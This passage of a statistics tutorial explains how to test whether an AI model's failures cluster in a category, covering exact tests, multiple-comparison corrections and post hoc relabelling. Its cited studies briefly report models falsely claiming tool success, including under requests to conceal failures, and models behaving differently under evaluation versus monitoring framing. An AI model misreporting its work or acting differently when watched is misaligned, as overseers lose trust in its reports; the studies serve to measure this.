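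The simple z test gives P = 0.009 for the same table, less than half of Fisher's value. It replaces the probabilities in the table with a smooth, symmetrical curve and puts 0.0047 in each tail. This is far too little for the upper tail, because the exact probability of five or more dose failures is 0.021. The lower tail covers gaps of 36 points or more in the opposite direction, but with 12 failures in all, the largest possible gap in that direction is 24 points, with failure rates of 0% for dose prompts and 24% for the others.

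A common rule is to use the z test (or the equivalent chi-squared test) only if every cell of the table has an expected count of at least 5. If topic made no difference, the expected number of dose failures would be 10 × 12/60 = 2, which is below 5. In one of Lydersen's examples, with 59 patients and a smallest expected count of 2.3, the chi-squared test gives P = 0.024 and Fisher's test gives P = 0.037.

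Fisher's test errs in the other direction. With 12 failures among the 60 prompts, four dose failures give P = 0.10 and five give P = 0.021, and no value in between is possible. An evaluator who calls results below 0.05 significant will therefore get a false positive only 2.1% of the time, rather than 5%, and will miss some real gaps. Statisticians call such a test *conservative*. The same problem arises in small samples generally. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* simulated 10,000 comparisons between two groups of ten, and only a few distinct P values occurred.

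An *unconditional exact test* reduces this problem. Fisher's test treats the total of 12 failures as fixed, but the evaluator fixed only the numbers of prompts, 10 and 50, and the model could have failed on any number of them. An unconditional test considers every possible total. It calculates the P value for each failure rate that the two groups could share and, in its basic form, reports the largest. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* reports that fixing the total loses up to 26% of the information.

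The choice of test can decide whether a result falls below 0.05. In a trial that Lydersen reanalysed, 1 of 34 children given a high dose of epinephrine survived for 24 hours after cardiac arrest, compared with 7 of 34 given the standard dose. Fisher's test gives P = 0.054 and an unconditional test gives P = 0.028. *Fisher’s exact test*, a documentation page for the Python library SciPy, shows the same pattern with Boschloo's test, an unconditional test that SciPy includes.

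An unconditional test is therefore preferable when the categories are small and the evaluator fixed their sizes but not the number of failures. Most tests of AI models meet these conditions. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to treat the total number of failures as fixed, so either test is defensible if the evaluator chose it in advance. It is not defensible to run both and report the smaller P value. Neither test corrects for picking the worst of six categories, which requires an adjusted P value.

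### A gap too small for the test to detect

A large P value may mean only that the category had too few prompts. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited a classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. They rebuilt the published system, ran it on 790 test clips and compared its errors by the language of each clip, including false positives, which are safe clips that the classifier flagged.

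The largest gap in false positive rate was between clips whose language the software could not identify and clips in English. Only a safe clip can produce a false positive, and only 12 of the 74 clips in the first group were safe. The classifier flagged 2 of those 12 (16.7%) and 4 of the 46 safe English clips (8.7%), a gap of 7.97 points. Fisher's test gave P = 0.59. If the classifier had flagged one of the 12 instead of two, the group's rate would have been 8.3%, slightly below the English rate.

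This result doesn't show that the classifier treats the two groups equally. For these counts, Newcombe's formula gives an interval of −9 to 37 points for the gap between their false-positive rates. Subasi and Chudziak estimated by simulation that their comparison had about an 11% chance of a significant result if the true rates equalled the observed ones. For an 80% chance, the true false-positive rate in the unidentified group would have to be about 45% to 50%, a gap of roughly 36 to 41 points. Because they had selected this pair for its large gap, they also tested every other pair and corrected for the number of tests. None of the six comparisons was significant.

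Subasi and Chudziak did find a difference at an earlier stage, where every clip supplied data. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces of a clip's speech and on-screen text. The median Vietnamese clip keeps 57.4% of its text under this limit, compared with 76.2% for the median English clip (P = 0.042 after correction for four tests). The limit might lead to more wrong decisions about Vietnamese clips, but they did not test this by retraining the classifier with a longer limit.

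### What the rest contains

The failure rate for "the rest" depends on how many prompts come from each category in it. In the invented example, the other five categories count equally because each has ten prompts. Nothing about users or the model requires equal weighting, and a different mix would produce a different gap.

A second weak category raises the failure rate among the other prompts, which makes the first category's gap smaller. If the model had failed on five of the ten drug-interaction prompts instead of two, with the dose results unchanged, the other prompts would have had 10 failures in 50. The gap would have shrunk from 36 to 30 points, and Fisher's P value would have risen from 0.021 to 0.10. If the evaluator had written 50 drug-interaction prompts and the model had failed on half of them, the failure rate among the other prompts would have been 33% and the gap only 17 points.

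The average also may not describe any of the categories in it. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 scenarios in which a tool had visibly failed, such as a file that would not open, and checked whether the models falsely reported success. Each scenario had one of five prompt conditions: the user made a neutral request, expected a particular answer, said the request was urgent, forced a choice between answers, or asked the model to conceal the failure.

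For the first three models, without special instructions, the false-success rate was 85.0% in the forced-choice scenarios and about 14% in the other four conditions combined, as calculated from the published rates. The combined figure includes one condition where false reports were also common, in which the user asked for concealment, and three where they were close to zero. Comparing 85% with 14% therefore hides the models' problem with concealment requests and makes the neutral scenarios look worse than they were.

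One remedy is to average the other categories' failure rates using stated weights, such as equal weights or weights that match the mix of questions users ask. In the example with 50 drug-interaction prompts, equal weights give the other categories an average rate of 20%, and the gap is 30 points again. With or without weighting, the evaluator should report the failure count for every category so that readers can see what the comparison group contains.

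Comparing each category with all the other prompts also produces results that depend on one another. All six comparisons in the invented example use the same 12 failures.

| Category (invented data) | Its failure rate | Rate of its rest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication doses | 50% | 14% | +36 |
| Drug interactions | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Emergency symptoms | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Pregnancy | 10% | 22% | −12 |
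| Mental health | 10% | 22% | −12 |
| Nutrition | 10% | 22% | −12 |

The differences add up to zero, as they must when all categories are the same size. Nutrition appears 12 points better than the other prompts largely because those prompts include the five dose failures. Without the dose prompts, the failure rates would be 10% for nutrition and 15% for the rest. An evaluator who reported one weakness and three strengths would be counting much of the same evidence four times.

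### Prompts that differ in more than their category

A gap between topics may come from the length of the prompts or the arithmetic they require. Suppose that eight of the ten dose prompts in the invented example are long, but only eight of the other 50 are.

| Invented data | Long prompts: failures | Short prompts: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Medication doses | 5 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| The rest | 5 of 8 | 2 of 42 |

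The totals are still 5 of 10 and 7 of 50. But long prompts fail equally often in both groups, and short dose prompts fail no more often than other short prompts. Length, or something that goes with it, could account for the whole 36-point gap. With only two short dose prompts, though, the test provides very little evidence about whether the topic also matters.

For this reason, Zhu and colleagues call their differences between prompt conditions diagnostic rather than causal. They did not write each scenario in five versions, and the forced-choice scenarios differed in content from the neutral ones, so the 85.0% may reflect the tasks as well as the pressure to choose. The 120 responses behind the 85.0% also come from only 20 scenarios, which three models each answered twice.

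Another comparison in their benchmark avoids this problem. Every scenario appeared under each of three sets of instructions to the model, so differences between scenarios cannot explain the result. Across six models, the false-success rate was 22.8% with ordinary instructions and 0.8% when the model had to state its status, evidence, limitations and next action separately. The 95% interval for this reduction, treating each scenario as one cluster, is 16.2 to 28.0 percentage points. But the new instructions changed several things at once, and the experiment does not identify which of them mattered.

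An evaluator cannot change a question's topic from doses to pregnancy and keep everything else the same, so the next best option is to match prompts on their other features. Ni and colleagues paired questions that Llama 3.3 failed on with questions that it did not. When the pairs were similar in the user's background, context and tone, topics no longer differed significantly between failures and non-failures. When the pairs were instead similar in background, topic and tone, the questions that led to hallucinations were longer (21.9 words against 17.1) and harder to read.

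These results suggest that the higher hallucination rate on medication questions partly reflects how the question generator phrased them. Topic may still have an effect, because a non-significant difference is weak evidence of no difference. The matching also discarded many failures, so the comparison of contexts used only 76 of the 134 hallucinations.

The pass rule may also be harder to meet in some categories than in others. Ni and colleagues counted a response to a question involving self-harm as an omission if it gave no crisis resources, even if the user had not asked for any. Responses to crisis questions therefore had to include something that most other responses did not need, which may help explain the 36.2% omission rate.

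Matching on length is not always right. If real questions about doses are usually long because people list what they have taken, a company that wants to know how often its users will see a failure should not match on length.

### Comparing the gaps of two models

A significant gap in one model and a nonsignificant gap in another don't show that only the first model has the weakness, though evaluators often conclude this. Suppose a second model takes the invented test and fails on 4 of the 10 dose prompts and 8 of the other 50. That is one fewer failure on the dose prompts and one more on the others than the first model had. The second model's gap is 24 points, with a Fisher P value of 0.10. The first model's P value was 0.021, so only the first model's gap is significant at the 5% level.

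Earlier work reported that language models perform worse in agglutinative languages, which build words by joining many separate parts, than in fusional ones, whose word endings combine several meanings. It then concluded from a non-significant P value that a family of models called Goldfish did not have this gap. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) argues that the P value cannot support that conclusion.

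The evaluator should instead estimate the difference between the two gaps, which statisticians call an *interaction*. In the invented example it is 36 − 24 = 12 points. Since both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator can pair their results:

1. For each prompt, score each model 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and subtract the second model's score from the first's.
2. Average these differences over the dose prompts, and separately over the rest.
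3. Subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose that both models failed the same four dose prompts and the same seven other prompts. The first model also failed a fifth dose prompt, and the second also failed an eighth prompt outside that category. The average differences, first model minus second, are 10 points (1/10) for the dose prompts and −2 points (−1/50) for the others, so the gap between them is again 12 points. Pairing leaves this estimate unchanged but reduces its standard error from about 23 points to about 10, because prompts that both models fail or both pass cancel out. Twelve points is still little more than one standard error, so the test does not establish that the models differ.

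Ten prompts are also too few for a textbook confidence interval around this estimate to be reliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons between two models and found that, in small tests, the intervals from all the non-Bayesian methods they tried contained the true value much less often than stated. They recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses the same pairing to study whether models' answers are more alike than people's. For each prompt, it averages over the models in a group, then takes the difference between models and humans. It then resamples the prompts at random 10,000 times to obtain an interval.

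*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, tests interactions directly. For each of 14 models, it estimates how much the effect of language depends on whether the prompt has a Korean context. The interval for this interaction excluded zero for three models, and two of those interactions remained significant after correction for 14 tests. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 14 models, which is compatible with chance (P = 0.18). That P value is slightly too low because it treats the models as independent, although they all answered the same tasks.

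Whether two gaps differ can also depend on the measure. A model that fails on 10% of dose prompts and 2.8% of the rest has a gap of 7 points, far smaller than the first model's 36, but the risk ratio is 3.6 for both. The first model therefore has the greater weakness on doses if the evaluator compares differences, but not if they compare ratios.

This matters whenever models differ greatly in overall performance. In *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, Murakami, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2026) gave six models 800 questions from the licensing examination for laboratory technicians. They compared accuracy on the 456 questions from subfields with many image questions and the 344 from subfields with few. All six models were less accurate on the first group. The gap was smaller for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the weaker GPT-4o-mini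 and Neva-22B, and the researchers concluded that more capable models handle visual material better.

They calculated a Newcombe interval for each model's gap, based on the number of questions even though each model answered every question three times. GPT-5 answered 93.9% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for a gap in percentage points. Its small gap may mean it handles images relatively well, or only that it makes few errors of any kind. Comparing the ratios of the error rates as well as the differences would help separate these explanations.

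## How looking at many categories produces false findings

Fisher's exact test gave P = 0.021 for medication doses, the worst category in the invented example. But the evaluator looked at six categories, and five failures on pregnancy or nutrition would have stood out just as much. When categories are small, the worst one can look much worse than average by luck alone. If the 12 failures fell at random on the 60 prompts, 55% of tests would have at least one category with four or more failures, which is at least double the overall failure rate.

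### The chance of at least one false positive

A *false positive* is a significant result where no true difference exists. Suppose an evaluator makes m comparisons, no true failure rates differ, and each comparison has a probability α of giving a false positive. Each one then avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If the comparisons are independent, they all do so with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, which leaves

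chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If no category truly differs, the chance of at least one false positive among six independent comparisons is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% at the usual α of 0.05. With twenty comparisons, it is 64%. Statisticians call this chance the *family-wise error rate*. The *family* contains every comparison from which the evaluator could have picked a finding, including those left out of the report.

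Real comparisons are seldom independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally able models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests. Each model belongs to three of the six pairs, so a model that scores high by chance can cause several false positives at once. The false positives are therefore concentrated in fewer simulations.

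The invented example departs from 26% mainly for another reason, which is that its counts are so small. Only five or more failures make a category of ten significant, since even a category with no failures gives P = 0.19, so each test's false positive rate is 2.1% and not 5%. The chance that at least one of the six categories has five or more failures is then

6 × 0.0206 − 0.0006 = 0.123

The multiplication counts twice any arrangement in which two categories each have five or more failures, so the small subtraction removes the extra count. Three categories cannot all have five or more, because that would require at least 15 failures.

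Small counts do not reliably prevent false positives, however. Suppose the same 60 prompts fell into 12 topics of five. Three failures in one topic would then give P = 0.0499, just under the usual threshold, and random scattering would produce at least one such topic in 52% of tests. This is higher than the 46% given by the formula for independent tests because each failure can land in only one topic. Two false positives therefore rarely occur in the same test, which spreads them across more tests.

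### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

A correction for multiple comparisons replaces each P value with a larger, *adjusted* one, which the evaluator compares with 0.05 as usual.

The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies every P value by the number of comparisons and caps the result at 1. For medication doses, this gives 6 × 0.0206 = 0.12. The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% no matter how the tests depend on one another.

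*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee with smaller multipliers:

1. Put the P values in order, smallest first.
2. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, down to 1 for the largest.
3. If any result is lower than the one before it, raise it to match. Cap all results at 1.

Holm's multipliers can shrink because, if every rejection so far was correct, fewer hypotheses remain that could be falsely rejected. If one was wrong, the family already contains an error, and further false rejections don't change that. Holm's adjusted P values are never larger than Bonferroni's, so Bonferroni's only advantage for P values is simplicity.

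The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. It allows some false positives as long as they make up a small part of the list on average:

1. Put the P values in order, smallest first.
2. Multiply the P value in position i by m/i.
3. Work back from the largest. If any result is higher than the one after it, lower it to match.

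In the invented example, the P values for the other five categories are 0.67 or higher, so only medication doses could be significant. All three methods multiply the smallest P value by six, giving 0.12. Their results differ when several P values are small. Suppose a second invented test gave P values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.020, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 for its six categories.

| P value (second invented test) | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
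|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| 0.020 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

One category differs significantly from the rest after Bonferroni correction, two after Holm and three after Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an evaluator who wants a shortlist of categories for further testing and can tolerate a few false leads. Holm is the better choice if wrongly identifying even one category as different would be a serious problem. The usual proof that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate covers only independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Comparing each category with the rest introduces some negative dependence, so the proof does not strictly apply.

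*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) shows how much the choice of correction can matter. It compares models' behaviour on harmful prompts framed as an evaluation log or a monitoring log, in 24 combinations of model and language. In two of the combinations, 18 prompts changed in one direction and 3 in the other, giving an exact P value of 0.0015, which Holm's procedure raised to 0.033. In two others, the split was 18 to 4, and Holm's procedure raised the P value from 0.0043 to 0.087, which is no longer significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have given less than 0.02.

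The overall change was in the same direction in all 24 combinations, but only four changes were significant after Holm's correction. The correction limits what we can conclude about any one combination. The 24 matching signs are still evidence of a general tendency, though they are not 24 independent pieces of evidence because the tests share models.

Evaluators can correct confidence intervals as well. Bonferroni's method calculates each of the six intervals at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/6, or 99.2%, so that all six contain their true gaps in at least 95% of repeated tests. For medication doses, the Newcombe interval runs from 7 to 63 points before the correction and from −0.4 to 69 points after it.

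### Shuffling the failures

A *permutation test* finds out by direct trial how large a gap chance can produce:

1. Record the largest gap between any category and its rest. In the invented example, it is 36 points.
2. Leave every prompt in its category, but deal out the 12 failures at random among the 60 prompts.
3. Record the largest gap in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The adjusted P value is the share of shuffles whose largest gap is at least 36 points.

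With ten prompts per category and 12 failures in total, a gap of at least 36 points requires at least five failures in one category. The share of shuffles that produce such a gap must therefore be close to the 12.3% calculated above, and would equal it if the evaluator tried every possible arrangement. This test keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% when topic makes no difference in any category. It needs no formula for how the comparisons depend on one another, because the shuffled data have the same dependence and the same small counts.

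If the categories differ in size, the largest gap will usually belong to a tiny category, since two failures in three prompts give a failure rate of 67%. In that case, the evaluator should record the smallest P value in each shuffle instead of the largest gap. If the model answered each prompt several times, the shuffle must keep each prompt's responses together, because they are not independent.

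### One test for all the categories

An evaluator can also ask whether failure rates differ anywhere among the categories, without naming one. The overall *chi-squared test* compares the observed number of failures and passes in each category with the number expected if topic made no difference, which here is 2 failures and 8 passes:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The failures contribute (3² + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 6 and the passes contribute 12/8 = 1.5, for a total of 7.5. Because the six categories share a fixed total, the test has 5 degrees of freedom, and P is about 0.19. The expected failure counts of 2 are too low for the chi-squared curve to be accurate, but an exact count of all arrangements gives a similar value, 0.22.

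This is higher than the 0.12 from the other methods because the overall test covers every pattern of differences at once. It would be more sensitive to three moderately weak categories than to a single very weak one. A significant result would also not show which categories differ.

Mandujano Reyes recommends running an overall test first, then comparing pairs with a correction for multiple comparisons. In the simulation with four equally able models, the overall test gave false positives 5.2% of the time and the Bonferroni-corrected comparisons did so 4.2% of the time. Mandujano Reyes then applied the method to six small open models' answers to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three, Mistral-7B against Yi-6B, missed the Bonferroni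 cutoff (P = 0.0034 against 0.0033) when Mandujano Reyes switched to an equally defensible statistical model. A ranking that depends on a pair this close to the cutoff is fragile, whether or not the difference is significant.

### Which comparisons belong to the family

Every correction requires the evaluator to count the comparisons, and the table of results rarely shows them all. Suppose that each of the 60 invented prompts also has a length label (short or long) and is in one of four languages. The family now contains 11 comparisons, with six for topic, four for language and one for length. Length adds only one because "short against the rest" and "long against the rest" are the same comparison. Bonferroni's adjusted P value for medication doses then rises from 0.12 to 0.23. If the evaluator also looks at every topic within every language, that adds 24 comparisons, and the adjusted P value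 rises to 0.72.

Trying several models and several definitions of failure also multiplies the number of comparisons. Six topics, three models and two definitions make 36. A category of ten prompts would then need to contain seven of the 12 failures to remain significant after Bonferroni's correction, because six would give an adjusted P value of 0.09.

Evaluators can partly avoid the extra false findings that come from trying several pass rules. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to choose one primary measure before running an experiment and to report the secondary measures whether or not they look favourable. An evaluator who does this can base the main claim on a family of six or 18 comparisons and report results under the other pass rule as secondary.

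Comparisons under two pass rules usually overlap a lot because a response that breaks the stricter rule often breaks the looser one too. Bonferroni's correction doesn't account for this overlap, so it requires more evidence than necessary. A permutation test can account for it. The evaluator keeps each prompt's results together across all models and pass rules, and also keeps the prompt's labels together. In each shuffle, the evaluator randomly pairs the sets of labels with the sets of results and records the smallest P value among all 36 comparisons.

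Comparisons that the evaluator made but did not report also raise the chance of a false finding. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, ranks nine models by their published scores on MMLU, another knowledge benchmark. It highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking but corrects for all 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps are not significant after this correction.

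A family of comparisons includes those made only by looking at a table. If an evaluator looks at six failure rates and runs Fisher's test only on the highest, the family has six members, even though the evaluator calculated only one P value.

No formula determines which tests belong in the same family, and researchers group them differently. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) treats 408 comparisons across models, languages and categories as one family in its main analysis, but uses a separate family of 22 for each model in another analysis. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of clinical AI, applies both Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections to 13 subgroup tests.

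*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrects for testing many words within each comparison, but not for making comparisons across nine domains, several models and several measures. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive. That is reasonable when a full correction would be hard to define, as long as the paper's conclusions do not present those patterns as established.

A workable rule is to include in the family every comparison that was searched to produce the claim. If the evaluator reports the weakest topic for each of three models separately, each model has its own family of six comparisons. If the main finding is the most striking weakness in any of the three models, the family has 18. Splitting one search into several small families after seeing the results makes the correction too weak.

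Testing a large family of comparisons reduces statistical power much less under Benjamini-Hochberg than under Bonferroni. With 408 comparisons, Bonferroni's cutoff for an unadjusted P value is 0.00012. If 200 of the 408 results were positive under Benjamini-Hochberg, its cutoff would be 0.0245. But Benjamini-Hochberg's 5% limit on false discoveries applies to the whole list. Most of the false positives might be in one language where the true effects are small, so a reader who looks up only that language can't rely on the 5% limit. For this kind of problem, *Beyond Third-Person Audits* recommends hierarchical methods, which control false discoveries at several levels of grouping.

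### How corrections perform in small AI tests

Corrections for multiple comparisons can be stricter than their stated 5% limit on the chance of any false positive, as Arawjo found when testing methods for evalstats. The simulations compared 3 to 20 groups, such as models, that all answered the same items. When results were pass-or-fail and the groups had no true differences, the Bonferroni and Holm corrections gave at least one false positive in 0.2% of simulations with 15 items, 1.0% with 30 and 2.6% with 100.

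Small counts explain much of this. The test that evalstats applies to a single pair of models had a false positive rate of only 0.9% with 20 items, before any correction. Small counts have the same effect in the invented example, where a category needs six failures to be significant after Bonferroni's correction. Chance produces such a category in 1.5% of tests, so the true family-wise error rate is 1.5%, not 5%. The permutation test has the same rate here because it also requires six failures.

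The excessive strictness makes real differences somewhat harder to detect, and switching between corrections helps only a little. Arawjo simulated pass-or-fail data and measured how often each method separated the truly best group from all the others. Bonferroni did so in 21.0% of simulations, Holm in 21.9%, and Benjamini-Hochberg in 26.0%. Arawjo included Benjamini-Hochberg only for reference because it controls the false discovery rate, not the family-wise error rate.

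Two less familiar methods each reached 22.8%. *Shaffer's procedure* improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. For instance, if model A differs from model B, a third model cannot be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. The *Romano-Wolf procedure* resamples the data to estimate how the comparisons depend on one another. It can fail with very few items, and gave false positives 7.8% of the time on real benchmark results with ten items. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure for fewer items or whenever any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Five of the six invented categories have fewer than five failures.

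These recommendations do not transfer directly to comparisons between categories. The simulations covered *repeated measures*, where every group has the same items, as when several models are tested on the same prompts. A category and the remaining prompts have no items in common, so their results cannot be paired. Arawjo lists intervals for such unpaired comparisons as not yet validated in evalstats. Shaffer's usual multipliers are also for comparing pairs of groups, not for comparing one group with all the others.

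Holm's procedure does not have this problem because it requires only valid P values, which Fisher's test provides for unpaired groups. Applying Holm's procedure to Fisher's P values is therefore a safe default for comparing each category with the rest. A permutation test is better when labels overlap or when the evaluator has tried several pass rules.

### The dispute over correcting at all

Some statisticians and methodologists reject routine correction for multiple tests. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that an error rate belongs to the particular claim a researcher reports. In this view, a claim about one null hypothesis depends on only one test, so its error rate stays at 5% however many other hypotheses the researcher tested. The family-wise rate applies to a different claim, that at least one of several null hypotheses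 is false, and using it to judge a single hypothesis is a fallacy because it assigns a property of the group to one member.

Rubin compares the situation to drug-testing 20 athletes. Searching the results and reporting only the positive one does not make that athlete's test less accurate. The family-wise rate may also be impossible to calculate. A researcher who keeps testing until something is significant might stop after two tests with these data but after ten with different data, so the family has no fixed size.

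The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whom Rubin quotes at length, defends the opposing view. She argues that a test supports a claim only if the procedure would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. A researcher who searches many comparisons for a significant one will probably find one even if every difference is due to chance. Mayo calls this a "hunting expedition" and argues that the P value calculated for the chosen comparison doesn't account for the search.

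If failures in the invented example were scattered at random, medication doses would have five or more in 2.1% of tests, and at least one category would have five or more in 12.3%. The 2.1% applies to an evaluator who would examine medication doses every time, and the 12.3% to one who would examine whichever category came out worst. That category would usually be a different one if the test were repeated with new prompts.

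Rubin's argument therefore applies to a claim whose subject did not depend on the results. A company that is about to add a dose calculator might ask only whether its model is weaker on dose questions. It does not need to correct its P value just because the same test set also covers nutrition. Six teams that each planned to check their own topic, and will each report whatever they find, don't need a correction either. But a manager who hears only from teams with significant results has the same problem as the evaluator who picks the worst category, because the reports were selected for their small P values.

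Mayo's argument applies to the claim "we looked for weak categories and found medication doses". Rubin would count this as a claim about a single hypothesis because it names one category. But the evaluator chose that category because of its failures and presents the result as the outcome of a search. A reader who wants to know how often such searches produce a false finding needs the 12.3%. The athlete comparison supports this too. Testing more athletes doesn't make the positive athlete's test less accurate, but with a 5% false positive rate, testing 20 innocent athletes would produce at least one positive result 64% of the time.

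A third type of claim requires every test to succeed, so it needs no correction on either account of the error rate. Suppose a developer will release the health assistant only if each category shows evidence of a failure rate below 30%. A model with a true failure rate of 30% in a category would pass all ten prompts there with probability 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8%, so the developer could require the model to pass every prompt in every category. Adding categories cannot raise the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model above 2.8%, since the model would still have to pass the unsafe category, but it does raise the chance of rejecting a safe model.

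Correcting for multiple comparisons also matters less when the evidence is very strong. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three models on ten prompts, with at least 240 responses per model to each prompt, and states that its tests are uncorrected. On a prompt about a payroll deduction, two of the models had rates of 4.1% and 70.7%, and the P value for the difference was so small that no correction for 30 comparisons could change the conclusion. The third model's rate was 9.3%. Its difference from 4.1% had P = 0.016, which a Bonferroni correction would raise to 0.48. Both results apply only to that prompt, because all the responses came from it.

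Correcting for many tests also does not replace planning the analyses in advance. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which varies the language of different parts of a harmful request, none of the primary comparisons remained significant after Holm's correction. One exploratory comparison, for the model Mistral in Spanish, remained significant after correction for 12 tests. The paper still labels this result exploratory, and the correction accounts only for those 12 tests, not for other analyses that the data might have prompted.

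In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) gave three small open models a tool that occasionally failed, and measured the length of their explanations and their stated confidence. The paper reports 18 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Its only safeguard against false findings is telling readers to treat every P value as exploratory. Mao argues that a mechanical correction would not make the paper more honest than this warning together with an effect size and standard error for each result.

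That is a defensible way to report a search, but readers have to correct for the number of tests themselves. The strongest results, with P < 0.0001, would survive Bonferroni's correction for 18 tests. Models told directly about a failure also reported lower confidence than models that had to notice it themselves, but that result would not survive, because the correction would raise its P value from 0.006 to 0.11. In an earlier analysis of 120 failures, being told also appeared to shorten explanations by about five words (P = 0.0095, or 0.17 after the same correction). When Mao added 90 more failures, the estimate fell to under four words and the uncorrected P value rose to 0.11.

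## Categories created or changed after the failures are seen

Corrections for multiple comparisons assume that the evaluator fixed the categories before seeing the results. *Post hoc relabelling* means creating, merging, splitting or renaming categories, or moving prompts between them, after seeing which prompts failed. This lets the failures shape the categories that the evaluator then uses to explain them. It often looks like tidying up, because a prompt filed under doses may belong elsewhere and two small categories may make more sense as one.

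### How relabelling changes a result

Each row of this table starts from the original invented results and makes one change. The model's responses stay the same throughout.

| Change made after seeing the failures (invented data) | Failures in the category | Failures in the rest | Fisher's P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 | 7 of 50 | 0.021 |
| Move two passing prompts out of medication doses | 5 of 8 | 7 of 52 | 0.006 |
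| Move one failing prompt into medication doses | 6 of 11 | 6 of 49 | 0.005 |
| Split off four prompts on children's doses, all of which failed | 4 of 4 | 8 of 56 | 0.001 |
| Merge pregnancy, mental health and nutrition | 3 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.10 |
| Move two failing prompts out of medication doses | 3 of 8 | 9 of 52 | 0.19 |

Splitting a category has the largest effect here. If all four prompts on children's doses are among the five that failed, a separate category for them has a failure rate of 100%. The evaluator could also have split the dose prompts by drug, unit of measurement or whether the user had already taken a tablet, and would probably have chosen the split that best isolated the failures.

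Merging categories can make them look like an area of strength. Pregnancy, mental health and nutrition each have a P value of 0.67 when compared with the rest, but together they have a P value of 0.10. Relabelling prompts can also hide a weakness. In the last row, a developer moves two failing prompts out of medication doses, which cuts the gap from 36 to 20 points.

Renaming a category can change the claim without changing any of the numbers. If the evaluator renames "medication doses" as "medication safety", readers will assume that the model is also weak on drug interactions, but it failed on 20% of those prompts, the same rate as on the whole test.

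### Moving two borderline prompts

Suppose the evaluator rereads the ten dose prompts and finds two that don't ask how much to take, both of which the model passed. One asks whether to take ibuprofen with food, and the other asks whether paracetamol is safe with alcohol. The evaluator therefore moves the first to nutrition and the second to drug interactions.

The reasons are respectable, but the evaluator looked for misfits only in the worst category and might have kept these two if the model had failed them. The failure rate on doses rises from 50% to 62.5%, the rate for the rest falls from 14% to 13.5%, and the gap grows from 36 to 49 points. Fisher's formula gives the probability that exactly five of the 12 failures fall on eight dose prompts:

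P(5) = C(12, 5) × C(48, 3) / C(60, 8) = 13,698,432 / 2,558,620,845 = 0.0054

The probabilities of six, seven and eight failures add up to P = 0.0058. Bonferroni's correction for six categories raises this to 0.035, compared with 0.12 before the move. The move has made the corrected result significant, although the evaluator has learned nothing new about the model.

Multiplying a P value by six corrects for choosing among six finished categories, but not for choosing among possible versions of each one. If each category has ten prompts, an evaluator who can drop up to two from a category can produce 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 versions of it, or 336 across all six categories.

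Changing categories after seeing the failures can greatly increase false positives. With the original categories, a category needs at least six failures to be significant after Bonferroni's correction, and the true family-wise error rate is 1.5%. If the evaluator can always find two passing prompts to remove from a category with five failures, then five are enough, and the rate rises to 12.3%, more than twice the 5% limit that the correction is meant to enforce.

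Nobody can calculate the right correction afterwards, because it depends on what the evaluator would have done if other prompts had failed. A permutation test could allow for relabelling only if the evaluator followed a fixed rule that a computer could repeat after every shuffle. If the rule were "remove two passing prompts from the worst category", the adjusted P value would be 0.12, the same as before the evaluator moved the two prompts. People don't follow such a rule when they judge which prompts seem borderline.

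### Inventing a category from the failures

An evaluator may also read the 12 failures, notice that five came from users in a hurry, and create a category called "urgent requests". If the evaluator applies this label only to failures, the category's failure rate must be 100%.

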